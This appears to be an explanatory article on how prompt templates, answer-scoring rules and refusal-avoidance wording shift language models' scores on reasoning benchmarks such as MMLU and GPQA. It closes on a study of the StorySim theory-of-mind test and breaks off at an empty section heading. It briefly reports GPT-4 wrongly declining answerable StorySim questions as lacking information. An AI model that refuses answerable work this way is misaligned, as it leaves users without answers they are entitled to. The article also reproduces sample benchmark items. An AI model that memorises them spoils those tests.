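# How prompt templates and refusal-avoidance wording change language models' scores on reasoning benchmarks

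## How a prompt becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and researchers and customers use them to compare models. Reasoning benchmarks contain questions that require some inference, in mathematics, science, law or everyday situations. To produce a score, a tester has to write each question into a prompt, collect the model's reply and decide whether it counts as correct. Choices at any of these steps can change the score, sometimes by tens of points, without any change in how well the model reasons.

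MMLU and GPQA Diamond come up often. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it includes only questions that two experts both answered correctly and that most skilled non-experts got wrong. Random guessing scores about 25% on either benchmark.

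### One question in two templates

In the dataset, a multiple-choice question is a record with the question text, a list of options and a note of which option is correct. A harness, the software that sends prompts to a model, collects the replies and scores them, inserts the question and usually the options into a prompt template. The template is the fixed text and layout that surrounds every question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced one MMLU question about US foreign policy through three harnesses. With its wording shortened, the question looks like this in the template of MMLU's creators:

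```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy.
What did the 2008 financial crisis do to America's reputation abroad?
A. It weakened support for the US economic model
B. It caused anger that the US had overstated the crisis
C. It raised support for American leadership under Obama
D. It cut worldwide use of the dollar
Answer:
```

EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, used this template in its harness in early 2023:

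```
Question: What did the 2008 financial crisis do to America's reputation abroad?
Choices:
A. It weakened support for the US economic model
B. It caused anger that the US had overstated the crisis
C. It raised support for American leadership under Obama
D. It cut worldwide use of the dollar
Answer:
```

The correct answer is A in both. Only the topic line and two labels differ. Other templates differ more from the original. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a "cloze" template that omits the options. The prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:", and the harness then checks how probable each option is as a continuation.

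Both prompts above are zero-shot, meaning they contain no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts some solved questions before the real one, and testers typically use five for MMLU. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, the largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% on MMLU zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot. Some of that gain may have little to do with knowledge, since the examples also show the model that it should answer with a single letter.

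A chain-of-thought instruction tells the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on the MultiArith set from 17.7% to 78.7%. Here the wording changed the reasoning, because the model worked through steps it had otherwise skipped. The instruction matters less for newer "reasoning" models, which learn in training to work step by step. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) used a chain-of-thought instruction for every model except reasoning models.

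The model may also receive a system prompt, a separate message before the question that sets its general role or behaviour. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research group Epoch AI, compared four implementations of GPQA Diamond and found that each used a different template. One sends the system message "You are a helpful assistant.", two send none, and OpenAI's simple-evals sends different messages to different models and none to reasoning models. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature (the setting for randomness in a model's output) for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point, that range was not statistically significant.

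### Three ways of scoring

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An evaluation harness can score those probabilities directly, or it can let the model write a reply and score the text.

Log-likelihood scoring reads the probabilities. For a prompt x and an option y made up of m tokens, the harness computes

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

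and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. Each added token can only lower the total, so long options are at a disadvantage, and some harnesses correct for this by dividing by the option's length in tokens or bytes. The tester must also decide what y is. MMLU's creators compared the four letters alone, while EleutherAI's early harness compared each letter together with the full text of its option. Hugging Face found that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% by the former method and 48.8% by the latter. Falcon-40B, a rival model, went from 55.8% to 52.7% and so overtook it. The prompts differed slightly too, but Stanford's harness HELM, whose prompt also differed from the original, gave LLaMA-65B 63.7%, so the scoring rule probably accounts for most of the gap.

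Log-likelihood scoring always produces an answer. Even if the model would most likely have written "I cannot tell", the harness records whichever of the four letters has the highest probability, so any reluctance to answer doesn't show in the score. The method also needs probabilities that many commercial services don't provide. It is still used for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, as in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026).

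With pattern matching, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for an answer. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used the simplest version, in which the model has to write the answer's letter. For longer replies, testers write search patterns called regular expressions. *ABCD* (2026) looks for phrases such as "answer is" and takes the last match, whereas Kojima and colleagues took the first capital letter in the model's final answer text. Given "B looks tempting, but the answer is C", the *ABCD* rule returns C and the Kojima rule returns B.

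Such details can change a score by more than 40 percentage points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues recorded 12.7% for a zero-shot prompt when the phrase that elicited the final answer was fitted to the answer format, and 54.3% when it was "The answer is". Random guessing would score about 50%, so bad reasoning is a much less likely explanation for the lower figure than replies in which the program found neither a yes nor a no.

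*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss across 36 models, all instructed to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. It compared a regular-expression scorer's results with labels from a large language model, which agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. On open-form mathematics, the scorer put Llama-3 70B 30.4 points too low, and 29.0 of those points came from replies it could not parse. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions because the scorer extracted something from nearly every reply but then failed to match it to the reference answer. More forgiving patterns would presumably have lost fewer points.

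An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a reply matches the correct answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used one for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and disagreed with only two of the 300 grades they checked by hand. But results depend heavily on the judge. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that, on MMLU replies, a Qwen-3 judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with their reference labels 98.6% of the time, while one with 0.6 billion agreed 50.2% of the time. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) went back to pattern matching for a multilingual version of MMLU after human checks showed that the judge was crediting wrong answers. The patterns found no answer option in 1.5% of 345,600 replies, which the paper scored as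 incorrect.

Many testers now combine methods for scoring answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, lists regular expressions for several multiple-choice tests and LLM graders for some free-text ones.

### Replies without an answer

A non-answer is a reply that yields nothing to score, and there are four kinds. In an abstention, the model replies that the question can't be answered, for instance for lack of information. In a policy refusal, the model or a filter around it declines the question on safety grounds. An unfinished reply stops before reaching an answer. Epoch AI traced some cases to hosting companies that set lower length limits than they advertise, to ten-minute timeouts, and to models that repeated a passage until they reached the length limit. An unreadable reply may well contain the right answer, but in a form that the scoring program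 fails to detect.

Papers do not use these words consistently. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) call GPT-4's replies of "not enough information" "prompt refusal". These replies are abstentions, because they have nothing to do with safety. The paper does distinguish them from the unfinished replies of DeepSeek's R1, which reached its length limit while reasoning. By contrast, the judge in *Cortex* (2026) uses a single label, "not attempted", for admissions of ignorance, refusals and answers too vague to grade.

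A single label for all non-answers is enough to count them, but not to show how to reduce them. A higher length limit helps with unfinished replies, and better search patterns help with unreadable ones. Refusal-avoidance wording, such as an assurance that every question has an answer, addresses replies in which the model declines to commit to one.

### Separating willingness from accuracy

Suppose a benchmark has N questions, the model gives M non-answers, and C of its answers are correct. The share of non-answers is r = M/N. Accuracy when answered is a = C/(N − M), the share of correct answers among the questions that the model did answer. If every non-answer counts as wrong, then

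score = C/N = (N − M)/N × C/(N − M) = (1 − r) × a

A template can thus raise the score by lowering r, the share of non-answers, by raising a, the accuracy when answered, or both. Suppose a model is given 200 questions under one template, gives 40 non-answers and gets 120 of the other 160 right. Then r is 20%, a is 75% and the score is 60%. The tester then adds a sentence saying that every question has an answer. Non-answers fall to 8, and the model gets 144 of the remaining 192 questions right. The score rises to 72%, but a is still 75%, so the whole 12-point gain comes from fewer non-answers.

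In practice, accuracy when answered (*a*) seldom stays constant, because the extra answers tend to be on questions where the model was unsure. If the model had guessed on those 32 questions and got 8 right, it would have 128 correct answers out of 192. Its score would still rise, to 64%, but its accuracy when answered would fall to 66.7%. That fall would not mean worse reasoning either, because it would come from the added guesses. A fairer comparison uses only the questions the model answered under both templates.

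The SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues reported fit the identity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35.0% of questions unattempted and got 44.5% of the rest right, and 0.65 × 44.5 gives its published score of 28.9%. GPT-4o scored 38.2% with 1.0% unattempted. (The paper gives its accuracy on attempted questions as 38.0%, which must be an error, because that figure cannot be lower than the overall score; the paper's own counts imply 38.6%.) GPT-4o answered more questions correctly, but Claude was right more often when it answered. For the StrategyQA result, the identity implies that if accuracy when answered had been 54.3% under both phrasings, a score of 12.7% would require about 77% of replies to be non-answers.

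Scoring errors can distort a. When a program extracts a correct answer but fails to match it to the reference, as happened with Qwen-3 32B, the error lowers measured accuracy but does not change r.

Testers can count non-answers as wrong, leave them out, or use a fallback, which passes refused questions to a second model that answers instead. The second model's accuracy on the questions it receives is b. The table applies each rule to the 200 questions under the original template, assuming that the fallback model receives all 40 unanswered questions and gets 20 right.

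| Treatment of a non-answer | Formula | Result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | (1 − r) × a | 60% | How often the model supplies a correct answer |
| Left out | a | 75% | How often an answer is right, once the model gives one |
| Answered by a fallback | (1 − r) × a + r × b | 70% | How often the two models together supply a correct answer |

When non-answers are rare, it makes little difference to the score whether they are counted as wrong or excluded. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them, but it obtained a valid score for 99.9% of its replies. Claude 3 Haiku, however, left 75.3% of SimpleQA questions unattempted, so it scores 5.1% if those count as wrong and 20.6% if they are excluded.

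Each rule also rewards something other than reasoning. If non-answers count as wrong, guessing never lowers a model's score, and a random guess on a four-option test earns a quarter of a point on average. Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer and scoring unattempted questions as zero, though the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. Leaving non-answers out favours a model that attempts only easy questions. With a fallback, the first model's score can rise because the second model improved, so testers still need r and a separately to judge how well the first model reasons.

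## Formatting changes that leave the question the same

Language models often score differently on templates that differ only in punctuation, capital letters, line breaks or option labels, even though a person would give the same answers. Researchers disagree about the reason. Some think that layout changes a model's answers. Others think that the answers hardly change, but that the scoring rule misses more of the correct ones under some layouts than others.

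### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a program called FormatSpread, which generates equivalent layouts and searches them for the highest and lowest score. It builds each layout, or format, from fields. A field consists of a descriptor (a label such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same order with the same descriptors, whatever the capitals, separators and spacing. These two are equivalent:

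```
Passage: <text>
Answer: <text>
```

```
PASSAGE - <text> || ANSWER - <text>
```

Multiple-choice formats can also label the options differently, with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, in brackets or followed by a full stop. When the labels change from A and B to I and II, FormatSpread changes the instructions to match. It also follows a few rules to keep the formats natural. For instance, if the original template has the same separator after "Passage" and "Answer", FormatSpread changes both together.

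Trying every format on every question would be expensive. With 320 formats and 2,500 questions, it would take 800,000 evaluations. FormatSpread therefore treats the search as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines without knowing their odds. Each format is a machine, and each play is a test on a small batch of questions. The program uses a method called Thompson sampling:

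1. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. After S correct answers to N questions, this is Beta(α + S, β + N − S), where α and β encode a starting guess based on the original format's accuracy.
2. It draws one random value from each distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It tests that format on a batch of new questions, updates S and N, and draws again.
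4. After spending half its budget, it searches for the worst format in the same way, picking the lowest draw each time.

The search method mostly tests formats that look good, but it still occasionally tests a format with few results because the distribution of that format's estimated accuracy is wide. With 51,200 evaluations of 320 formats, the method estimated the spread, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, to within one point. Dividing the same number of evaluations equally among the formats gave an error of up to four points. Improving a format one change at a time would probably work badly, because small changes didn't move accuracy in a consistent direction. In series of three formats, each one change away from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily about a third of the time, as it would if the formats were in random order.

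Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. They tried ten random formats per task, and the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. Several spreads exceeded 70 points, and the largest was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Spreads remained large with bigger models, more solved examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). In a wider search over 320 formats, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2, while LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6.

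The maxima are extreme cases from many combinations of model and task, so the medians better describe the usual effect. The spread also grows with the number of formats tested, and going from 10 to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Most of the tasks involve classifying a short text or choosing between a few options, so the figures do not apply directly to hard reasoning questions.

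A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. When one format outscored a second on one model, it also did so on another model only 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the pair of models, compared with 50% by chance. Testing every model with the same format may therefore unintentionally favour some of them.

The same paper contains early evidence that the scoring method affects the spread. The median spread of 7.5 points comes from comparing the probabilities of the valid options, a method that always yields an answer. When the reply instead had to begin with the correct answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Across tasks and formats, the share of replies that matched any valid option, right or wrong, correlated with accuracy at 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and at 0.93 or more for the Falcon models. Much of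 the added spread therefore probably came from replies that matched none of the valid options.

In one of the paper's examples, which involves sorting short passages into four types of stereotype, the two scoring rules give very different results. By the probability rule, accuracy was 4.3% with colons after "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without them. By the matching rule, it was 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without. Both results appear to come from the same model, LLaMA-2-7B. Non-answers cannot explain the 4.3%, because the probability rule has none. Guessing would score around 25%, so the model must have ranked a wrong category first for nearly every passage. But if the better format depends on the scoring rule, neither rule's scores are a reliable guide to how well the model can sort the passages.

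GPT-3.5's median of 6.4 points comes from the matching rule because OpenAI did not provide the full probabilities, whereas LLaMA-2-70B's median of 17.1 comes from the probability rule. The gap between the two medians may therefore understate how much steadier GPT-3.5 was.

### One character between the solved examples

A few-shot prompt needs a separator between its solved examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators (a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols) and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They tested models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge). The table gives the spread in scores, in percentage points, for the instruction-tuned version of each open model.

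| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

Sensitivity depended on the benchmark as much as on the model. Qwen's score varied by 23.5 points on MMLU and by less than two points on ARC-Challenge. Gemma's score varied by 10.5 points on ARC-Challenge, mostly because of one separator. The line break gave 69.7%, while the other 29 separators gave between 59.2% and 61.8%.

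The paper says the choice of separator can put any model in first place, but its full MMLU results only partly support this. When the three smaller models all use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma leads with the other five, and Llama-3.1-8B never leads.

GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with an "@" sign. But the authors had to score it differently from the other models because OpenAI's interface gave them no log probabilities. GPT-4o wrote replies instead, and a regular expression searched them for the answer letter. The harness's usual pattern failed to parse the replies, so the authors wrote their own, but they do not say how many replies it missed. The question mark and the colon (48.9%) account for most of the spread. The exclamation mark gave 61.0%, and every other separator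 gave between 65.1% and 78.6%. Some of the lowest scores may well be parsing failures.

The harness scored the open models by comparing log probabilities, so unreadable replies cannot explain their low scores. Even so, those scores may not reflect the models' knowledge. In a separate experiment, the authors fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a public set of instructions, and it scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU under all 30 separators. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.8% and reached 52.0% at best. A gap in knowledge that large is unlikely, given that Llama-3.1-8B is the bigger model. It may have tended to start its replies with words rather than a letter, in which case the harness was comparing four small and unstable probabilities.

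As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose telling the model in the prompt which separator to expect. This raised Qwen's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. (The paper's summary table swaps some labels and gains in its MMLU row, but the full results confirm these figures.) Sometimes the spread grew along with the average. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, and its spread grew from 29.1 to 46.4 points.

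The strongest evidence that separators affect the model itself comes from a lookup task, in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model has to return the value for a given key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The researchers then removed parts of the input to measure how much each one influenced the output. The correct key had 25% more influence when the separator was a line break than when it was a space, so the separator changed how the model used the examples. The effect could be much weaker on MMLU, where the examples mainly show what an answer should look like.

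### The case that scoring is to blame

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that most reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates per benchmark. Four were open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing existing ones, so they vary in wording as well as layout. Of the 12 multiple-choice templates, eight label the options with letters and four with numbers. Several require a set phrase in the answer, such as "I have chosen option [choice]".

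The authors first scored the models with conventional methods. For the multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), they compared log-likelihoods, but only for the open models. For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, they counted the words the models' answers shared with the reference answers. For MATH, a set of competition problems, a program extracted the final answer and compared it algebraically with the correct one. They then used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. For SimpleQA, they used only a judge.

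Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge is their most striking case. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

The templates may explain this. If the prompt specifies an answer in the form "I have chosen option C", a model that follows instructions will put most of its next-token probability on "I". The harness compares only the probabilities of the option labels, which are then small.

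Switching to a judge therefore changes two things on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The model writes a reply instead of having its probabilities read, and a more flexible scorer grades it. Gemma-2's written answers were about equally accurate under every template, but no pattern-matching program scored them in this comparison, so the result does not show that such a program would have misread them.

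MATH allows a closer comparison because both methods can score written solutions. On that benchmark, the conventional program ranked models as consistently as the judge did. Hua and colleagues conclude that a well-designed program can be as stable as a judge. However, the MATH templates were a less demanding test, since they mostly swap headings such as "Problem", "Task" and "Solution", and some differ only in their solved examples.

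To measure how consistent the rankings were, the authors ranked the models under each template and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of templates. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order under both templates, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The table shows the average correlations for the multiple-choice benchmarks.

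| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

### Where the GPQA results fall short

The table supports the authors' argument well for ARC-Challenge. For GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the three benchmarks, it supports the argument only if the comparison includes the commercial models. Among the same four open models, using the judge raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.50, but the models' order still changed a lot.

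The higher figure for all seven models says little about stability. For K models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. With four models, a correlation of 0.50 means that Σd² averages about 5. Now add three commercial models that always take the first three places in the same order. The sum stays at 5, but K(K² − 1) grows from 60 to 336, so the correlation becomes 1 − 30/336, or 0.91. The reported figure is 0.90. Even if the four open models appeared in random order each time, the correlation for all seven would be 0.82.

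A low correlation can occur even when a template changes the scores only slightly. If the four open models were nearly tied on GPQA Diamond, changed answers on a few questions could change their order. A tester ranking the four models would still get different rankings from different templates.

A human check gives more direct evidence about individual answers. Three students read Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates and marked each reply right or wrong. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. On the other 24 GPQA questions, Gemma-2 was right under at least one template and wrong under at least one other. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the model always chose the most probable next token, and rigid scoring cannot explain it either, because people read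 the replies.

Hua and colleagues take the human check as a sign that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That claim is too strong for GPQA, but the 52% also makes the verdicts look less stable than they were, because a single odd verdict among 12 breaks full agreement. Their other measure, Fleiss' kappa, was 0.67 on GPQA, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This implies that two templates picked at random gave different verdicts on at most about one question in six.

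Such changes can leave the overall score almost the same. Suppose switching templates makes 15 wrong answers right and 14 right answers wrong. On a 198-question benchmark, the score rises by only about half a percentage point, even though 29 answers are graded differently. A small standard deviation across templates therefore shows that the average score is stable, but the model may still answer individual questions differently.

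The judge seems to have been reliable on GPQA, where its verdicts agreed with the students' majority verdicts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.98. On NarrativeQA, kappa was only 0.67. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge barely changed the average scores or the rankings.

The wording of a judge model's prompt can also affect its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two judging prompts with the same meaning on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven of ten. The sample is tiny, and the judges had to choose the better of two responses, which leaves more room for opinion than checking a reply against a known answer.

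### How much unreadable replies explain

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured the readability of replies separately from their accuracy. The study tested four models on seven question-answering tasks using five "wrappers", templates that each ask for a different form of reply: the answer alone, JSON (a data format with named fields), labelled lines, labelled lines between begin and end markers, or reasoning followed by a final answer. With 200 questions per task and five runs of each, this produced 140,000 replies.

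The Format Sensitivity Index is the spread in accuracy across the five wrappers. A second index is the spread in parseability, the share of replies from which the program could extract an answer. Averaged over the tasks, the accuracy spread was 76.3 points for Microsoft's Phi-4, 55.4 for Gemma-2-9B, 22.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. The corresponding parseability spreads were 96.9, 74.3, 28.4 and 0.3 points, so the models ranked in the same order on both indices.

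Phi-4 did especially badly with JSON. The prompt prohibited Markdown, but 85.3% of the model's replies began with the Markdown marker for a code block. The program could parse only 2.8% of its JSON replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. With begin and end markers instead of JSON, accuracy exceeded 75%. Removing the code marker before extracting the answers would presumably have recovered many of those lost.

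Across the 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper, accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.825. Mehta also fitted a regression that controlled for average differences between models, tasks and wrappers. Parseability explained 82% of the remaining variation in accuracy, and a one-point rise in parseability went with an average rise of 0.82 points in accuracy.

This relationship is partly arithmetic. The study counts an unreadable reply as wrong, so accuracy equals the share of replies that are readable multiplied by the accuracy of those replies. If models got 82% of their readable answers right under every wrapper, the slope would be 0.82. The regression is therefore good evidence that unreadable replies caused most of the differences in this experiment, but it does not establish that accuracy on readable replies stayed constant. Some wrappers did better than others even when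 nearly all replies were readable, which may reflect a change in the answers themselves.

Replies can also be unreadable for reasons other than scoring errors. Mehta limited replies to 24 tokens, or fewer than 20 words, which leaves very little room for reasoning, and one wrapper asks the model to reason before answering. Many of the replies to that wrapper must have stopped before reaching an answer, so no judge could have found one. The 82% is thus closer to an upper limit on what better scoring could recover in this experiment, and it would probably be lower with a normal length limit.

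Other studies have found similar failures in reasoning models and in mathematics. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) scored replies with a strict parser and a more lenient one, and traced much of Phi-4-Reasoning's poor performance under the strict parser to final answers that were missing or could not be extracted. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six prompt wordings on six models. The prompt shows the word "ANSWER" in a box as a placeholder, and some replies copy the placeholder instead of filling it in. The extraction program can read these replies, but they contain no answer, so the paper reports copied placeholders and missing boxes separately from accuracy.

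### What remains with better scoring

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, come closest to separating scoring errors from real drops in accuracy. They compared free-form replies with replies in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and counted a correct answer even if the model got the format wrong. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, asking for a structured reply lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 points when a program extracted the answers and 6.6 points when an LLM judged them. The program had missed correct answers such as "10%" where the reference answer was "10", so about a third of the apparent loss came from scoring.

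Further tests suggest that the remaining loss comes from the model rather than from replies that can't be parsed. Some software forces valid output by blocking any token that would break the format. For the six open models in the study, this raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free-form replies. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy.

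One likely cause is that formatting leaves less room for reasoning. The structured reply was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers were most likely to change from right to wrong where reply length changed most.

Format requirements didn't always lower scores. On GPQA Diamond, most differences were not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format without forcing it. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% and 89.3% on hard mathematics problems with ordinary reasoning prompts, but Haiku fell far behind once both had to follow a format. A model that copes with one set of format requirements may therefore struggle with another.

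*Composition Collapse* (2026) reports a small test in which Qwen2.5-7B answered 122 questions under two templates. Both asked for an answer in XML tags, and one also asked for one to four sentences of reasoning. Removing the reasoning request changed the final answer on most of the questions and sharply increased abstentions. Every reply contained the closing tag, so scoring is very unlikely to explain the difference. But this change goes beyond formatting, because it removes a step of the work.

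The next table compares strict and more flexible scoring in studies that report both. The first three rows come from Hua and colleagues, who also tested two older models to check whether newer ones had become more robust. The last row comes from Lee and colleagues.

| What the study measured, in percentage points | Strict scoring | LLM judge | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, standard deviation across templates | 28 | 0.5 | 2% |
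| Llama-2-7B-Chat, standard deviation across templates | 14.1 | 1.8 | 13% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (v0.1), standard deviation across templates | 3.9 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Ten models on MATH-500, average loss from structured formats | 10.1 | 6.6 | 65% |

How much of the variation comes from scoring rather than from the model depends on what the template changes. When templates only rephrase the instructions or relabel the options, scoring appears to account for roughly three quarters or more of the variation in an instruction-tuned model's average score. When the template also constrains how the model writes out its reasoning, scoring may account for only about a third. These estimates may not hold for base models, such as the LLaMA-2 versions that Sclar and colleagues tested, because Hua and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models.

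When a judge scored the answers, the four open models' ARC-Challenge scores had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1.1 points across the 12 templates. If the 12 scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points between the best and worst templates. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gap would be about six points. These gaps are far smaller than the 50 points or more that strict scoring can produce, but they are large enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

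## Twelve prompts for a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs

Testers sometimes reword a prompt to get answers from a model that keeps declining to answer. Getachew and Saparov did this for StorySim, a program that generates stories about people moving between rooms and asks where one character thinks another is. GPT-4 often replied that there was "not enough information", although every question had an answer, so they tried twelve sets of instructions and counted the refusals under each. They posted the paper in June 2025 and later revised it to add newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Getachew's website lists it as a spotlight paper at a 2025 workshop on simulating social behaviour with language models.

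### How StorySim generates a story

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. In the classic test, the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models' training data probably includes many versions of this story. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 100% on five-event StorySim stories that copied the Sally-Anne setup, but on random stories of the same length GPT-4 scored only 75% and R1 87%.

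StorySim builds each story from a plan called a storyboard, written as D = (C, φ, G, E, n). C is the set of characters, φ is an action such as "enters", G is a map of which locations connect, E is a list of fixed events, and n is the total number of events. The program puts the fixed events at their set times and fills the remaining slots with random moves that don't conflict with them. It then turns each event into a short sentence, such as "Charlie enters room_3."

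A first-order question asks what one character believes about where another is. In the main experiments, the plan for these questions has eight characters, six locations and 100 events. If the two characters are Bob and Alice, it runs as follows:

1. At event 10, Bob and Alice are in the same room.
2. At event 11, Alice goes to a second room, and Bob sees where she goes.
3. For a set number of events, only the other characters move.
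4. Alice goes to a third room without Bob's knowledge.
5. Only the other characters move until the story ends.

The number of events in step 3 is the "mislead distance". A much shortened story might look like this:

```
Bob enters room_3.
Alice enters room_3.
Alice enters room_1.
Danny enters room_2.
Georgia enters room_4.
Alice enters room_5.
Question: Where does Bob think Alice is?
```

The answer is room_1, the last place Bob saw Alice go. A model that tracks Alice but ignores what Bob could see would answer room_5.

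A second-order question asks what one character believes about another character's belief:

```
Bob enters room_3.
Charlie enters room_3.
Alice enters room_3.
Alice enters room_1.
Charlie enters room_4.
Alice enters room_4.
Alice enters room_5.
Question: Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
```

Charlie saw Alice leave for room_5, but Bob doesn't know that the two of them met again. As far as Bob knows, Charlie last saw Alice go to room_1, so the answer is again room_1.

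The paper pairs the second-order question with one that has the same answer but doesn't mention anyone's beliefs: when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did she go? Most models did better on this version, with GPT-4 and R1 among the few exceptions. GPT-5.4 did very well on it but struggled with the question about beliefs.

To check that people could do the task, Getachew and Saparov gave 50 belief questions each to 12 students who had not seen it before. The students averaged 96% correct, or about 24 mistakes in 600 answers. So the stories contain enough information to answer the questions, at least for readers who make the usual assumptions about what people believe.

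### Refusals and the accuracy curves

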